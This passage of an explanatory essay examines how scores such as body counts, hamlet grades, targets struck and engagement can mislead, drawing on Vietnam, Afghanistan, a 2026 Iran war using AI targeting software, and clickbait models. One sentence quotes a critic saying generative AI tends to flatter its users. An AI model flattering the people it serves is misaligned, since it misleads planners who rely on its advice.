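American leaders disagreed about whether r was positive. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued that bombing in reprisal would deter guerrilla warfare by punishing it. In game theory terms, he expected the insurgents' best response to be to stop. American leaflets also warned villagers that villages sheltering the Viet Cong would be bombed, and advised them to ask the guerrillas to leave. But unarmed villagers could seldom make armed men go, and a threat gives people no reason to obey if they expect to be punished anyway. The bombing was also inaccurate. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105,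 a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target.

### How a rounding rule decided where bombs fell

The effect of bombing is hard to measure because air forces bomb places where guerrillas are already strong. Those places would have more guerrilla activity than others even if the bombs did nothing. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by using an old scoring system.

From 1967, American advisers graded the security of South Vietnamese hamlets from A to E on their general impressions. Two reviews in 1968 showed that the grades didn't always match conditions on the ground, so a consulting firm designed a more objective version. From July 1969, advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade:

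1. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started with all five grades equally likely and revised their probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.
2. It gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, and worked out the hamlet's expected points in each group.
3. It rounded each of these 19 results to the nearest whole number.
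4. It combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until a single grade remained.

When the program combined two scores, it rounded each to the nearest whole number, then averaged them and rounded down. Planners saw only the final grade, which was an A for a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.5 (two fives) but a B for one with 4.7 and 4.49 (a five and a four).

The details of the formula were fairly arbitrary. The designers surveyed officers in the field to find out how likely each answer was in a secure or an insecure hamlet. The officers' estimates varied so widely that the designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

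Planners scheduled most air strikes in advance and considered the hamlet grade among other factors. On average, aircraft or artillery hit near a hamlet in 28% of months. In the quarter after a grade came out, the share of months with strikes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cut-off than for those just above it. The two groups had been similar until then, so the extra strikes were distributed much as if at random.

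Nobody in the field could have deliberately moved a hamlet across a grade cut-off, because the computer never printed the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct them from old data tapes and uncatalogued documents at a military base. They also found that in 1969, when the computer was already calculating grades but planners did not yet receive them, hamlets just below the cut-offs had no more strikes than those just above. The grades did not appear to directly affect the deployment of ground troops, naval forces or aid teams.

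The table gives Dell and Querubin's estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average level, which was strikes in 26% of months over the rest of the American war.

| | Average in the sample | Estimated change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack the hamlet in a given month | 16% | +9 |
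| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households take part in noncommunist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

These figures are extrapolated from a smaller difference. Over the rest of the war, the share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cut-off than in those just above it, and guerrilla squads operated there about 4.5 points more often. Dell and Querubin scaled this difference up to the average level of bombing, which also magnified the uncertainty. The true effect on guerrilla squads could plausibly be from 5 to 49 points, and the effect on attacks is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. But public opinion surveys and the armed forces' records point in the same direction.

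The increase in guerrilla squads is the best evidence that bombing created new insurgents. These squads consisted of villagers who fought part-time near their homes, so their spread can't simply reflect fighters moving in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also found that bombing a village had little effect on nearby villages. Any effect was in the same direction as in the bombed village, so the guerrillas were not just moving from one village to another.

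Anger probably mattered more than lost income. Bombing seems to have affected the economy less, and more slowly, than it affected security, although the economic data are noisy. In RAND Corporation interviews with 2,400 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors between 1964 and 1968, volunteers were more likely than forced recruits to report grievances against the government, such as the killing of a relative. They were also more likely to report economic hardship, so poverty may have played some part.

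Some also hoped the bombing would drive peasants into the cities, where the government could control them more easily. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called this "forced-draft urbanization". Dell and Querubin found no clear effect of the bombing on hamlet populations.

More bombing was associated with more recorded Viet Cong deaths. A commander judged by the body count would have seen progress in places where the guerrillas were gaining ground. But because the count was so unreliable, it doesn't establish that more guerrillas died. Ground troops may also have caused some of the extra deaths, since they operated more often near heavily bombed hamlets as the war went on.

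The Air Force's bomb tonnage fits the definition of the failure more closely. The Air Force did drop the bombs, but the bombing led more villagers to join the insurgency, and the South Vietnamese government lost ground. The tonnage figures did not reflect any of this harm.

The estimates apply to bombing guided by little intelligence. If planners had known that an important target was in a hamlet, they would have bombed the hamlet whatever its grade. Such strikes don't affect the comparison, and they may have worked better.

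### Bombing that lowered the next grade

Many of the 169 questions dealt with guerrilla activity, so when bombing brought more guerrillas, the hamlet's next grade tended to be worse, and a worse grade brought more bombing. Dell and Querubin found signs of this in the following quarter, when going from no strikes to the average level made a hamlet 19 percentage points less likely to be in the more secure of two groups.

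The chance of a strike in any month rose steeply as grades fell. It was about 5% for hamlets that barely earned an A and 10% for those that just missed it. It was 25% for hamlets that barely earned a B and 30% for those that just missed it. For hamlets that barely earned a D it was 55%, and for those that just missed it and got an E, nearly 75%.

The chance of being bombed was about 50% on both sides of the line between C and D. Security didn't get noticeably worse just below that line, though it did below the other three. This is what one would expect if the bombs did the damage and not the grade itself.

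A planner could easily mistake the loop for good targeting. If a hamlet's rating fell from B to C after a strike, the guerrillas seemed to have been there all along. The bank in the worked model would be in a similar position if it retrained its filter only on the fraud that the filter had produced.

Unlike the body count, the hamlet grade was a reasonable measure of the wider goal, since large changes in it tracked changes in security. But planners used it to choose targets and did not use it to judge the strikes afterwards. The historian Gregory Daddis, whom Dell and Querubin cite, says the main failing was relying on summary statistics without thinking enough about what they implied for policy.

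Dell and Querubin got similar results when they ignored the rounding and used ordinary regressions, so analysts at the time could have found a warning in their own data. Without the rounding, though, those analysts could not have ruled out the more comfortable explanation that aircraft were going where the guerrillas were already gaining strength.

### The Army's region and the Marines' region

A second comparison uses the boundary between two military regions in South Vietnam. The US Marine Corps commanded the northernmost region, and the US Army commanded the region just south of it. The Marines placed small units in villages to work with local militias, built schools and clinics, and preferred measures that tracked such work. The Army relied on large search-and-destroy raids and heavy firepower.

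In 1967, Army units took over some districts from a Marine division. The military historian Austin Long found that the Army used 88% of its shells in those districts for "harassment and interdiction", which meant firing at a general area without a specific target. People there became refugees five times as fast as they had under the Marines.

Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, using data from before the Marines left in 1971. They estimate that on the Marine side an armed Viet Cong presence was 56 percentage points less common and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less common. Schooling and health care were also better there. But the Viet Cong's political organisation was about equally active on both sides, and the difference in overall security could be due to chance. The guerrillas on the Marine side may have fought less without giving up their hold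 on the villages.

People in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. This evidence is weaker because interviewers had visited only 13 hamlets close to the boundary, so Dell and Querubin had to include places up to 100 kilometres away. Some people may also have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.

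The Army and the Marines differed in other ways too. Army officers moved out of combat posts after six months, while Marine officers could stay for a year and may have learned more. Maps from 1929 show more roads on the Marine side. But the two services' recruits had similar test scores, and the Viet Cong had attacked both sides of the boundary about equally before the Marines arrived. Dell and Querubin think the results would be hard to explain without the difference in strategy, but they can't say which part of the Marines' approach mattered.

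The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the scores, because the Army might have fought the same way if nobody had counted bodies. It does not show whether the Marines' approach did better than staying out of the war would have.

### How much force is too much

Force can weaken an enemy but also bring it recruits. Rosendorff and Sandler's *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004) models a government that decides how hard to strike a terrorist group, which then chooses between an ordinary attack and a "spectacular" one. Like the bank, the government moves first and has to anticipate the response. But its choice also affects how much support the group has, because harsh measures create grievances that attract recruits.

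A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the best level of force lies. Suppose a group has 200 fighters and each raid removes ten of them. The first raids hit well-known targets and anger few people, but later ones rely on weaker intelligence and harm more bystanders. If the government carries out x raids a month, x²/2 people join the group, which then has

200 − 10x + x²/2

fighters at the end of the month.

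| Raids in the month | Fighters removed | New recruits | Fighters at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 168 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 16 | 160 | 128 | 168 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 24 | 240 | 288 | 248 |

The group is smallest after ten raids, when one more raid would recruit about as many people as it removed. If raids also harm the government in other ways, it should stop earlier. For example, if each raid did as much harm as two more fighters, the best number would be eight. An agent scored on fighters removed would carry out as many raids as it could.

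A government that carries out 16 raids could truthfully say that the raids shrank the group from 200 fighters to 168. But four raids would achieve the same result, so the government would do better to carry out fewer. Comparing 16 raids with none shows whether the raids helped overall, but not whether the last few did.

A small excess of force can do great harm if it leads the group to switch from ordinary to spectacular attacks. Suppose the group switches once it gains at least 60 recruits in a month. The eleventh raid raises recruitment from 50 to just over 60, which leaves the group's size almost unchanged but triggers spectacular attacks.

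Rosendorff and Sandler conclude that governments are most likely to use too much force when they expect heavy losses from terrorism and find force easy to use. A government may also use more force than is best for the world as a whole if the terrorist group carries out its spectacular attacks in other countries, because the government then ignores part of the harm.

In the model, a crackdown reduces attacks when the government is on the left side of the curve and increases them when it is on the right, so the model alone cannot predict which will happen. This may explain why some studies find fewer attacks after a crackdown and others find more. Commanders need to know which side they are on, and evidence from one war may not apply to another.

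### Afghanistan, Iraq and Chechnya

Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, looked for backlash in the records of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF. Between January 2009 and March 2010, ISAF recorded 4,077 civilians killed or wounded, more than 86% of them by insurgents. The researchers compared these casualties with 24,937 violent incidents, by district and two-week period.

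The amount of fighting in a district has systematic causes, but how many bystanders a firefight injures depends a good deal on luck. Condra and colleagues therefore matched districts with similar recent violence and a similar ethnic mix in the same quarter of the year, and checked whether attacks rose more where ISAF had harmed more civilians.

According to the revised paper of October 2010, a typical ISAF incident, with two civilian casualties, led to one more violent incident in an average district over the next six weeks. The figure is still six in the introduction, but it is one in the abstract, results and conclusion.

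The paper reports that each casualty per 1,000 residents predicted 0.03 more attacks per 1,000 residents. Because both rates are per 1,000 residents, population cancels out, and two casualties would mean only 0.06 more attacks, or 0.18 if the 0.03 applies to each two-week period separately. Even an estimate of one additional attack may therefore be too high. The direction of the effect is better established than its size.

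An article from Type Investigations, a reporting organisation, adds to the confusion by describing all 4,077 casualties as deaths. It also quotes Radha Iyengar, one of the researchers, as saying that attacks on foreign forces rose whichever side had caused the casualties. In the revised paper's matched comparison, however, casualties caused by insurgents had no reliable effect. Jacob Shapiro, another of the researchers, told the reporters that the effect took about 14 weeks to fade, but in the paper it peaks at 14 weeks.

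Condra and colleagues considered four ways civilian casualties could affect later violence. Relatives and neighbours might seek revenge. Insurgents might use the deaths as propaganda across the country. Local people might stop giving information to the foreign forces. Operations that harm civilians might also hit important insurgents, which would reduce attacks for a while.

Revenge fit the evidence best, because attacks rose over months rather than days, and only in the district where the casualties had occurred. The effect was concentrated in mostly Pashtun areas, and the Pashtun social code puts a high value on avenging harm. However, ISAF harmed few civilians in other areas, so the estimates there are too imprecise to rule out a similar effect. In the regressions that Condra and colleagues ran alongside the matching, the lasting increase was clear only for roadside bombs, not for attacks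 as a whole. They had no count of recruits, so they inferred recruitment from the attacks.

The same methods showed no lasting effect in Iraq between 2004 and 2008, though an earlier study by Condra and Shapiro, using weekly data, had found a brief one. In an average Sunni district, a typical incident in which coalition forces killed civilians led to about 0.6 more attacks in the following week. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks fell. Condra and Shapiro think Iraqis punished whichever side was responsible by withholding information from it or giving information to its opponent.

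Condra and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the insurgents faced different constraints in each country. The war in Iraq was largely urban, with many foreign troops who could act quickly on a tip, so the insurgents depended on their neighbours not informing on them. Rural Afghanistan had fewer troops and fewer witnesses, and the insurgents were limited mainly by the number of people willing to fight. This explanation is plausible, but two countries are too few to test it.

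In *Bombing to Lose?*, a study of Afghanistan, the political scientist Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks rose after air strikes, but that civilian deaths explained little of the rise. He thinks insurgents attacked to show local people that the strikes had not beaten them. If he is right, the strikes still provoked a backlash, but it came from the insurgents' resolve rather than from new recruits.

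Both findings could be right. Air strikes caused only about 6% of the civilian casualties that Condra and colleagues attribute to ISAF, so their result rests mainly on casualties from gunfire, shelling and road accidents, which Lyall's explanation doesn't cover. A family may take revenge for a shooting at a checkpoint, and an insurgent commander may respond to an air strike even if it harmed no civilians.

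Lyall's earlier study of Chechnya is harder to reconcile with the Vietnamese evidence. He compared shelled and unshelled villages before and after Russian artillery fire. Dell and Querubin report that insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages. Lyall argues that chance largely determined which villages were hit, because the gunners were often drunk and had orders to fire at random intervals. The shelling was much like American harassment fire in Vietnam, yet it seems to have suppressed attacks.

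Fewer attacks don't necessarily mean fewer insurgents, since shelling could also have scattered them or left villagers too frightened to shelter them for a time. A principal whose wider goal included the villagers' lives would count the shelling as a failure even if attacks fell. But the study is evidence against the view that indiscriminate violence always produces more attacks.

### Insurgent math

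General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded ISAF, gave a popular version of the recruitment argument in an October 2009 speech quoted by Type Investigations. If an area has ten insurgents and an operation kills two, he said, subtraction leaves eight. There may be only two left if the other six decide that insurgency is too dangerous, but he thought 20 was more likely, because each dead man has relatives and friends who want to fight back. People often call this "insurgent math".

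Both outcomes correspond to values of r in the crossover formula. If two deaths make six people quit, r is −3. If two deaths turn ten insurgents into 20, 12 people have joined, and r is 6. For the insurgency to grow this way, people close to the dead must blame those who killed them, and some must take up arms as a result. These recruits must outnumber the people killed and the people scared off combined.

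There is good evidence that civilians blame counterinsurgents for the harm they cause, at least where foreign troops did the killing. Dell and Querubin cite a 2013 survey experiment in Afghanistan by Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai. People harmed by forces on the government's side became more supportive of the Taliban, but harm from the Taliban did not increase support for the government by as much. In Iraq, by contrast, people seem to have blamed both sides.

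Anger over civilian casualties appears to spread less widely than commanders feared. The US counterinsurgency manual, quoted in World Politics Review, warns that air strikes can give insurgents "a major propaganda victory". But Condra and colleagues found no sign that civilian casualties in one part of Afghanistan led to more attacks in another. This fits McChrystal's account, in which the recruits are the brothers, sons and friends of those killed.

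Vietnam provides the most direct evidence that some angry people take up arms, because Dell and Querubin could observe the local guerrilla squads. In Afghanistan, Condra and colleagues could observe only later attacks, and Lyall's explanation would account for an increase in attacks even if no new fighters had joined.

Whether recruitment outweighs fear depends on the war. Recruitment outweighed fear in the bombed Vietnamese hamlets and probably in Pashtun areas of Afghanistan. Condra and colleagues found no lasting increase in violence in Iraq, and in Chechnya fear seems to have outweighed recruitment. McChrystal's figure of two insurgents is therefore possible, though he thought it the less likely outcome.

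Showing that the recruits outnumber the dead is harder still. The evidence on Vietnamese squads comes closest, because the estimates reflect the force that remained after the bombs had killed some of its members. But the data record only whether a squad existed, not how many people were in it. Where bombs mostly miss the guerrillas, even a little recruitment will exceed their losses.

None of these studies supports a particular multiplier. Command Sergeant Major Michael Hall, one of McChrystal's aides, estimated that each civilian death created 20 insurgents. He noted that the insurgency had grown from 1,500–2,000 people to 30,000–35,000 in four years. At 20 recruits per death, about 1,400 to 1,700 deaths would account for all of that growth, leaving no role for corruption or any other cause. Commanders could see the danger without an exact multiplier, and *Calibrating violence* (Gregory,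 2022) describes how coalition forces used counts of civilian casualties to calibrate their use of force.

McChrystal was talking about dead insurgents, and Hall about dead civilians. Condra and colleagues studied harm to civilians, and Dell and Querubin studied bombing near homes, where planners often didn't know who was there. Neither study shows that an army gains an enemy when it kills a fighter it has correctly identified. If most recruits are avenging the deaths of bystanders, the insurgency's growth depends heavily on how often the army kills the wrong people, and counting dead farmers as guerrillas hides those mistakes.

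## Targets struck as a measure of success in the 2026 Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Americans published a running count of targets struck, much as the US Army had counted bodies and the Air Force bombs in Vietnam. AI software helped to find and choose the targets. The first day's strikes hit more than 1,000 of them and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nine months later Iran was still attacking tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the Gulf's oil.

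In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment. He says the military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He blames "an excessive focus on operational outputs" for the lack of a meaningful victory.

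Feldstein's claims are not enough to make the war a case of the failure defined earlier. For that, American forces or their software must have worked to a score based on targets struck. Iran must have changed its behaviour because of how they pursued that score, and the change must have harmed what the United States wanted without showing up in the count.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around anything that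 looks like a target, and analysts check the labels. A user can then pick a target and compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, let analysts ask questions about the data in plain English. The models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

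In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

### How many targets

The table combines three totals from editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), named after the American campaign, with the first-day figure, which Defense One (2026) took from military statements. The daily averages are approximate because the totals are rounded.

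| Period | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 13 days | about 6,000 | 420 |
| To 28 March | more than 11,000 | 310 |
| To 6 April | more than 13,000 | 220 |

O'Connor gives 13,000 as the number of targets struck after one month, but CENTCOM had counted just over 11,000 by then and did not report 13,000 until 6 April.

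He also writes that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, considered the list of targets in Iran "mostly exhausted". The original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), applies that remark only to two weeks of strikes around the strait that month. Cooper added that 20% of the targets designated for the main campaign had still not been struck, and that finishing them was a possible next step.

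### Whether anyone worked to the count

CENTCOM's fact sheets gave totals for targets struck and Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed, and one also counted combat flights. None of these figures measures how many missiles Iran could still launch or how many ships were getting through the strait.

Officials also praised the software by citing the number of targets struck. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, summed up the campaign that Maven supported as "13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the software had contributed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon also credited Grok, Musk's language model, with helping to deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours. But Israel National News quotes Cooper giving almost the same number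 for all American strikes in that period, so the figure is weak evidence of Grok's own contribution.

Noah Sylvia, a specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, said in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo also had commanders "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

Still, officers don't necessarily work to the number in a press handout. In July Cooper judged the strikes around Hormuz by their effect on Iran's ability to attack ships, and saw no point in continuing them without a return to major combat. A commander who cared only about the count would have had less reason to stop. The United States counted and publicized the targets it struck, but it is unknown whether promotions, orders or Maven's rankings depended on that count, because the relevant records are secret.

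A count of targets also doesn't show whether they were the right ones. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, though earlier reports gave higher figures. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but that a wall separated the two by 2016.

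The Pentagon has not released its review of the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the review attributes the strike to outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

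The disaster at Minab differed from the kind Feldstein's argument suggests, because the children's deaths did not depend on any Iranian response. But it shows why someone has to look beyond the number of targets struck. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

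### What Iran changed

The clearest change was in the Strait of Hormuz, where shipping was so badly disrupted by 20 March that President Trump was considering ending the war without reopening the strait, according to Axios' *Trump considers "winding down" Iran war without opening Hormuz Strait* (2026). A ceasefire in June reopened it after months of disruption, though India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iran asked ships to register.

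Trump declared the ceasefire over on 10 July, according to The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026), and American aircraft began bombing the coast around the strait. Iran hit another tanker around the tenth night of strikes, The Irish Times' *Iran attacks another tanker in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports. Trump paused the bombing on 24 July.

Axios' *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026) reported at the end of August that Iran was restoring its radar, air defences and anti-ship missiles to target ships more accurately.

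Iran may also have found another way to lay mines. CENTCOM counted more than 30 Iranian minelayers damaged or destroyed in the first 13 days. On 29 November and 3 December, American forces destroyed uncrewed boats that they said were trying to mine the strait. Iran seems to have turned to these boats because it had lost ships, although it could have planned to use them before those losses.

*Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, claims that many of the July strikes hit decoys, empty crates and abandoned boats. Iran has an interest in making the strikes look useless, but if the claim is true, the number of approved targets struck could be accurate even though Iran lost little.

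The effect on missile production is much harder to establish. CENTCOM struck factories and storage bunkers, but most of the evidence on how much survived, and on whether Iran dispersed its missiles in response, is secret intelligence.

### The pace of the strikes or the war itself

The war clearly disrupted shipping in the strait, since traffic recovered with the ceasefire and slowed again when fighting resumed. This doesn't show that the pace of the strikes caused the disruption, because Iran had strong reasons to use its control of the strait in any war that began with the killing of its supreme leader.

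The timing also counts against pace as the main cause, since Iran's attacks should then have eased as the strikes slowed. By 6 April the daily rate of strikes had fallen to about a fifth of the first day's. By late November the two sides were exchanging only occasional strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), yet Iran was still attacking ships.

However, the early strikes destroyed much of Iran's navy and air defence, which may have had the lasting effect of making attacks on tankers its best remaining option, much as a strong card-fraud filter can make the telephone a thief's best option. A slower campaign that destroyed the same ships and missile sites would have done the same, so any such effect would come from the Americans' choice of targets rather than the speed of the strikes.

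To separate the two, one would need a similar war with the same aims and a slower campaign. There isn't one.

### Whether AI changed the result

Maven seems to have made the campaign faster, but estimates of how much differ widely. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) says only that the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war.

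Neither figure shows how much the software contributed. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the opening attack "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Analysts had therefore identified many of the first day's targets well before the war. Maven may have helped them rank those targets and assign weapons, which is useful but different from finding 1,000 targets in a day.

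After the first day, the supply of targets probably did not limit American strikes. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on the programme that puts its capacity at 5,000 targets in a single day, but American forces struck an average of about 320 a day from the second day on. Aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth bombing were all possible limits.

Speed mattered most against targets that moved. According to LatestLY, Caine said in April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had emerged during the fighting. A crew that can fire a missile and drive away within minutes will escape if headquarters takes an hour to approve a strike. Cooper said more generally in March that AI tools let commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Stanley likewise argues that software should process data quickly while people supply context and legal judgment.

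This case is compatible with Feldstein's criticism. Faster decisions can save American lives and stop Iranian launches whether or not the campaign as a whole is achieving anything. The psychologist Gary Marcus goes further in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, where he argues that generative AI is unsuited to strategy because it lacks a robust model of the world and tends to flatter its users. But even a model with excellent foresight would have helped little if planners used it only to find and rank targets, just as foresight didn't help the bank that scored its filter on cards alone.

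Without Maven, the United States might have hit fewer targets, or needed more staff and time to hit the same ones. No one knows whether either would have changed Iran's response.

### What the strikes achieved and what they didn't

At the start of the war, the United States aimed to weaken Iran's missile forces and destroy what remained of its nuclear programme, according to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026). The White House also listed Iran's navy and defence industry as targets. The website Attack of the Fanboy noted that this list of core objectives did not include normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

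Judged against that list, the campaign achieved a good deal. By 6 April American forces had damaged or destroyed more than 155 vessels and struck air defences, command centres and missile sites across the country. Iran's closure of the strait did not reverse any of this damage, though Iran later rebuilt some of what it had lost.

The July strikes also had a measurable purpose. Cooper said they had "significantly degraded" Iran's ability to attack ships. Over the following weeks, American forces took control of most of the strait through strikes, mine clearance and escorts. By 4 December they had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf, carrying two billion barrels of oil, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. This total is hard to reconcile with O'Connor's reference to "the few oil tankers" braving the passage.

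But the strait was open before the war, so the escorts were restoring access that the United States had in February without fighting. Iran was still attacking tankers on 4 December, and its top security official said that its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. Iran says the strait is closed, while CENTCOM says that ships are getting through under American protection. American forces were also blockading Iranian ports, and peace talks had stalled. Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the conflict had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections.

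Iran's response therefore did not defeat the original aims, but it seriously harmed a wider goal that included open shipping and an end to the war. How far the harm outweighed the gains is still unclear, partly because the state of Iran's missile and nuclear programmes is secret.

The count of targets struck could not reflect this harm, because it can only rise and Iran's response gave the Americans more to hit. Each mine-laying boat Iran launches and each radar it rebuilds is another possible target. One person quoted by Axios in August described the proposed strikes on rebuilt sites as a way to "mow the lawn". A commander judged by the count would get credit each time a rebuilt site was struck again.

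### "Could we" and "should we"

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) examines the problem at the level of single strikes. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser asks "could we strike it in compliance with international law" and a policy adviser asks "should we?" The legal adviser can apply fairly well-defined rules, but no fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question.

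He gives the example of a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths, whom intelligence has located in a crowded district. A strike on him may be legal, but it can still anger a third party whose support a settlement will need, divide a coalition, or lead local people to stop giving an army information. Some of this harm would be backlash, but a quarrel among allies would be only a side effect.

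Summers thinks militaries can't keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed, but he doesn't want them to give up AI targeting. He asks allied governments to agree now on which judgments people should still make, and he wants them to use the technology to improve oversight.

Someone could ask "should we?" about each of 13,000 strikes, however, and still fail to foresee the closure of the strait, because no strike on a single radar or patrol boat was likely to provoke it. The policy adviser's question also has to cover the whole campaign, including what Iran would do with its remaining weapons and how long it could keep that up. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Maven now serves every American combatant command, but that the war showed the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture.

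## Recommender systems and the people who produce for them

Social networks, video sites and search engines use *recommender systems*, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Companies often score this software on engagement, meaning clicks, comments, shares or time spent. Engagement is as easy to count as targets struck, and here too the people affected can change what they do. But the company wants to keep most of these people, because they supply the content it shows.

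The recommender system ranks posts by predicted engagement. Creators notice which of their posts do well and make more like them. Their new posts change what the system can choose from, and its next version learns from posts that people wrote to suit the last one. This is a case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data.

Users' habits could also narrow through a feedback loop that doesn't depend on creators uploading anything new. Someone who sees mostly football clips will watch some of them, and a system that learns from this history will offer more football. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) studies this loop with language models playing the users, and cites an earlier simulation in which repeated retraining strengthened a bias towards popular items. To detect a response from creators, researchers therefore have to look at what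 people post, because a new ranking rule immediately changes what users see even if the supply stays the same.

### Whether creators are adversaries

Creators are adversaries only in a weak sense, because they need the site to keep its viewers. But if a misleading title wins a video maker 1,000 extra clicks and makes viewers trust the site slightly less, the maker gets all the clicks and bears almost none of the harm from the lost trust.

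Spammers and influence operations share far fewer interests with the platform. Google defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems into featuring content prominently. A spammer may not care whether users ever come back, and an influence operation may succeed by misleading them.

A video site loses when a good creator gives up, unlike a bank that has deterred a thief. The site can often find a ranking rule under which honest work is a creator's best response. If a creator aims to deceive, the site can only make the deception unprofitable or remove it. Many cases fall in between, such as a software company with a decent product that publishes a list of the "best" software and ranks its own product first.

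### A model of clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can attract attention in two ways. They can raise a post's quality q, which users like, or add clickbait b, which users dislike. In one version of the model,

engagement = q + b

user's benefit = q − b/t + α

creator's cost = q + γb

Here t is the user's tolerance of clickbait, α is the benefit of a post that took no effort, and γ is the cost of clickbait, which is always lower than the cost of quality. Each creator makes one post and earns 1 if the site shows it. The user would refuse any post that gave them a negative benefit, so the site leaves those out and shows the remaining post with the most engagement.

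Suppose there are two creators, t and α are both 1, and clickbait is free (γ = 0). Each creator then adds as much clickbait as users will tolerate, which is b = 1 + q. In equilibrium, each picks a quality q uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A post of quality q then wins with probability q and costs q to make, so every quality gives the same expected payoff. The user's benefit is always q − (1 + q) + 1 = 0.

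If the site ranks by quality instead, creators choose quality in the same way but have no reason to add clickbait. If it picks posts at random, they have no reason to make any effort. The table gives averages for the post the user sees.

| Site ranks by | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
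| Chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement scores by far the highest but leaves users no better off than if they had stayed away. The engagement is real, but the score omits the users' loss, so this example fits the definition of the failure.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance and α is positive, engagement ranking always serves them worse than random ranking. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit from either rule. When users differ in tolerance, either rule can do better.

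Average quality falls as clickbait takes more effort to produce. If γ rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example, the average quality of the post shown drops from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators have to put effort into clickbait that they would have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that sites could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking rules, which would make the rules easier to game. But users in this example are slightly better off when γ is higher, since they see less clickbait and their average benefit rises from 0 to 0.08.

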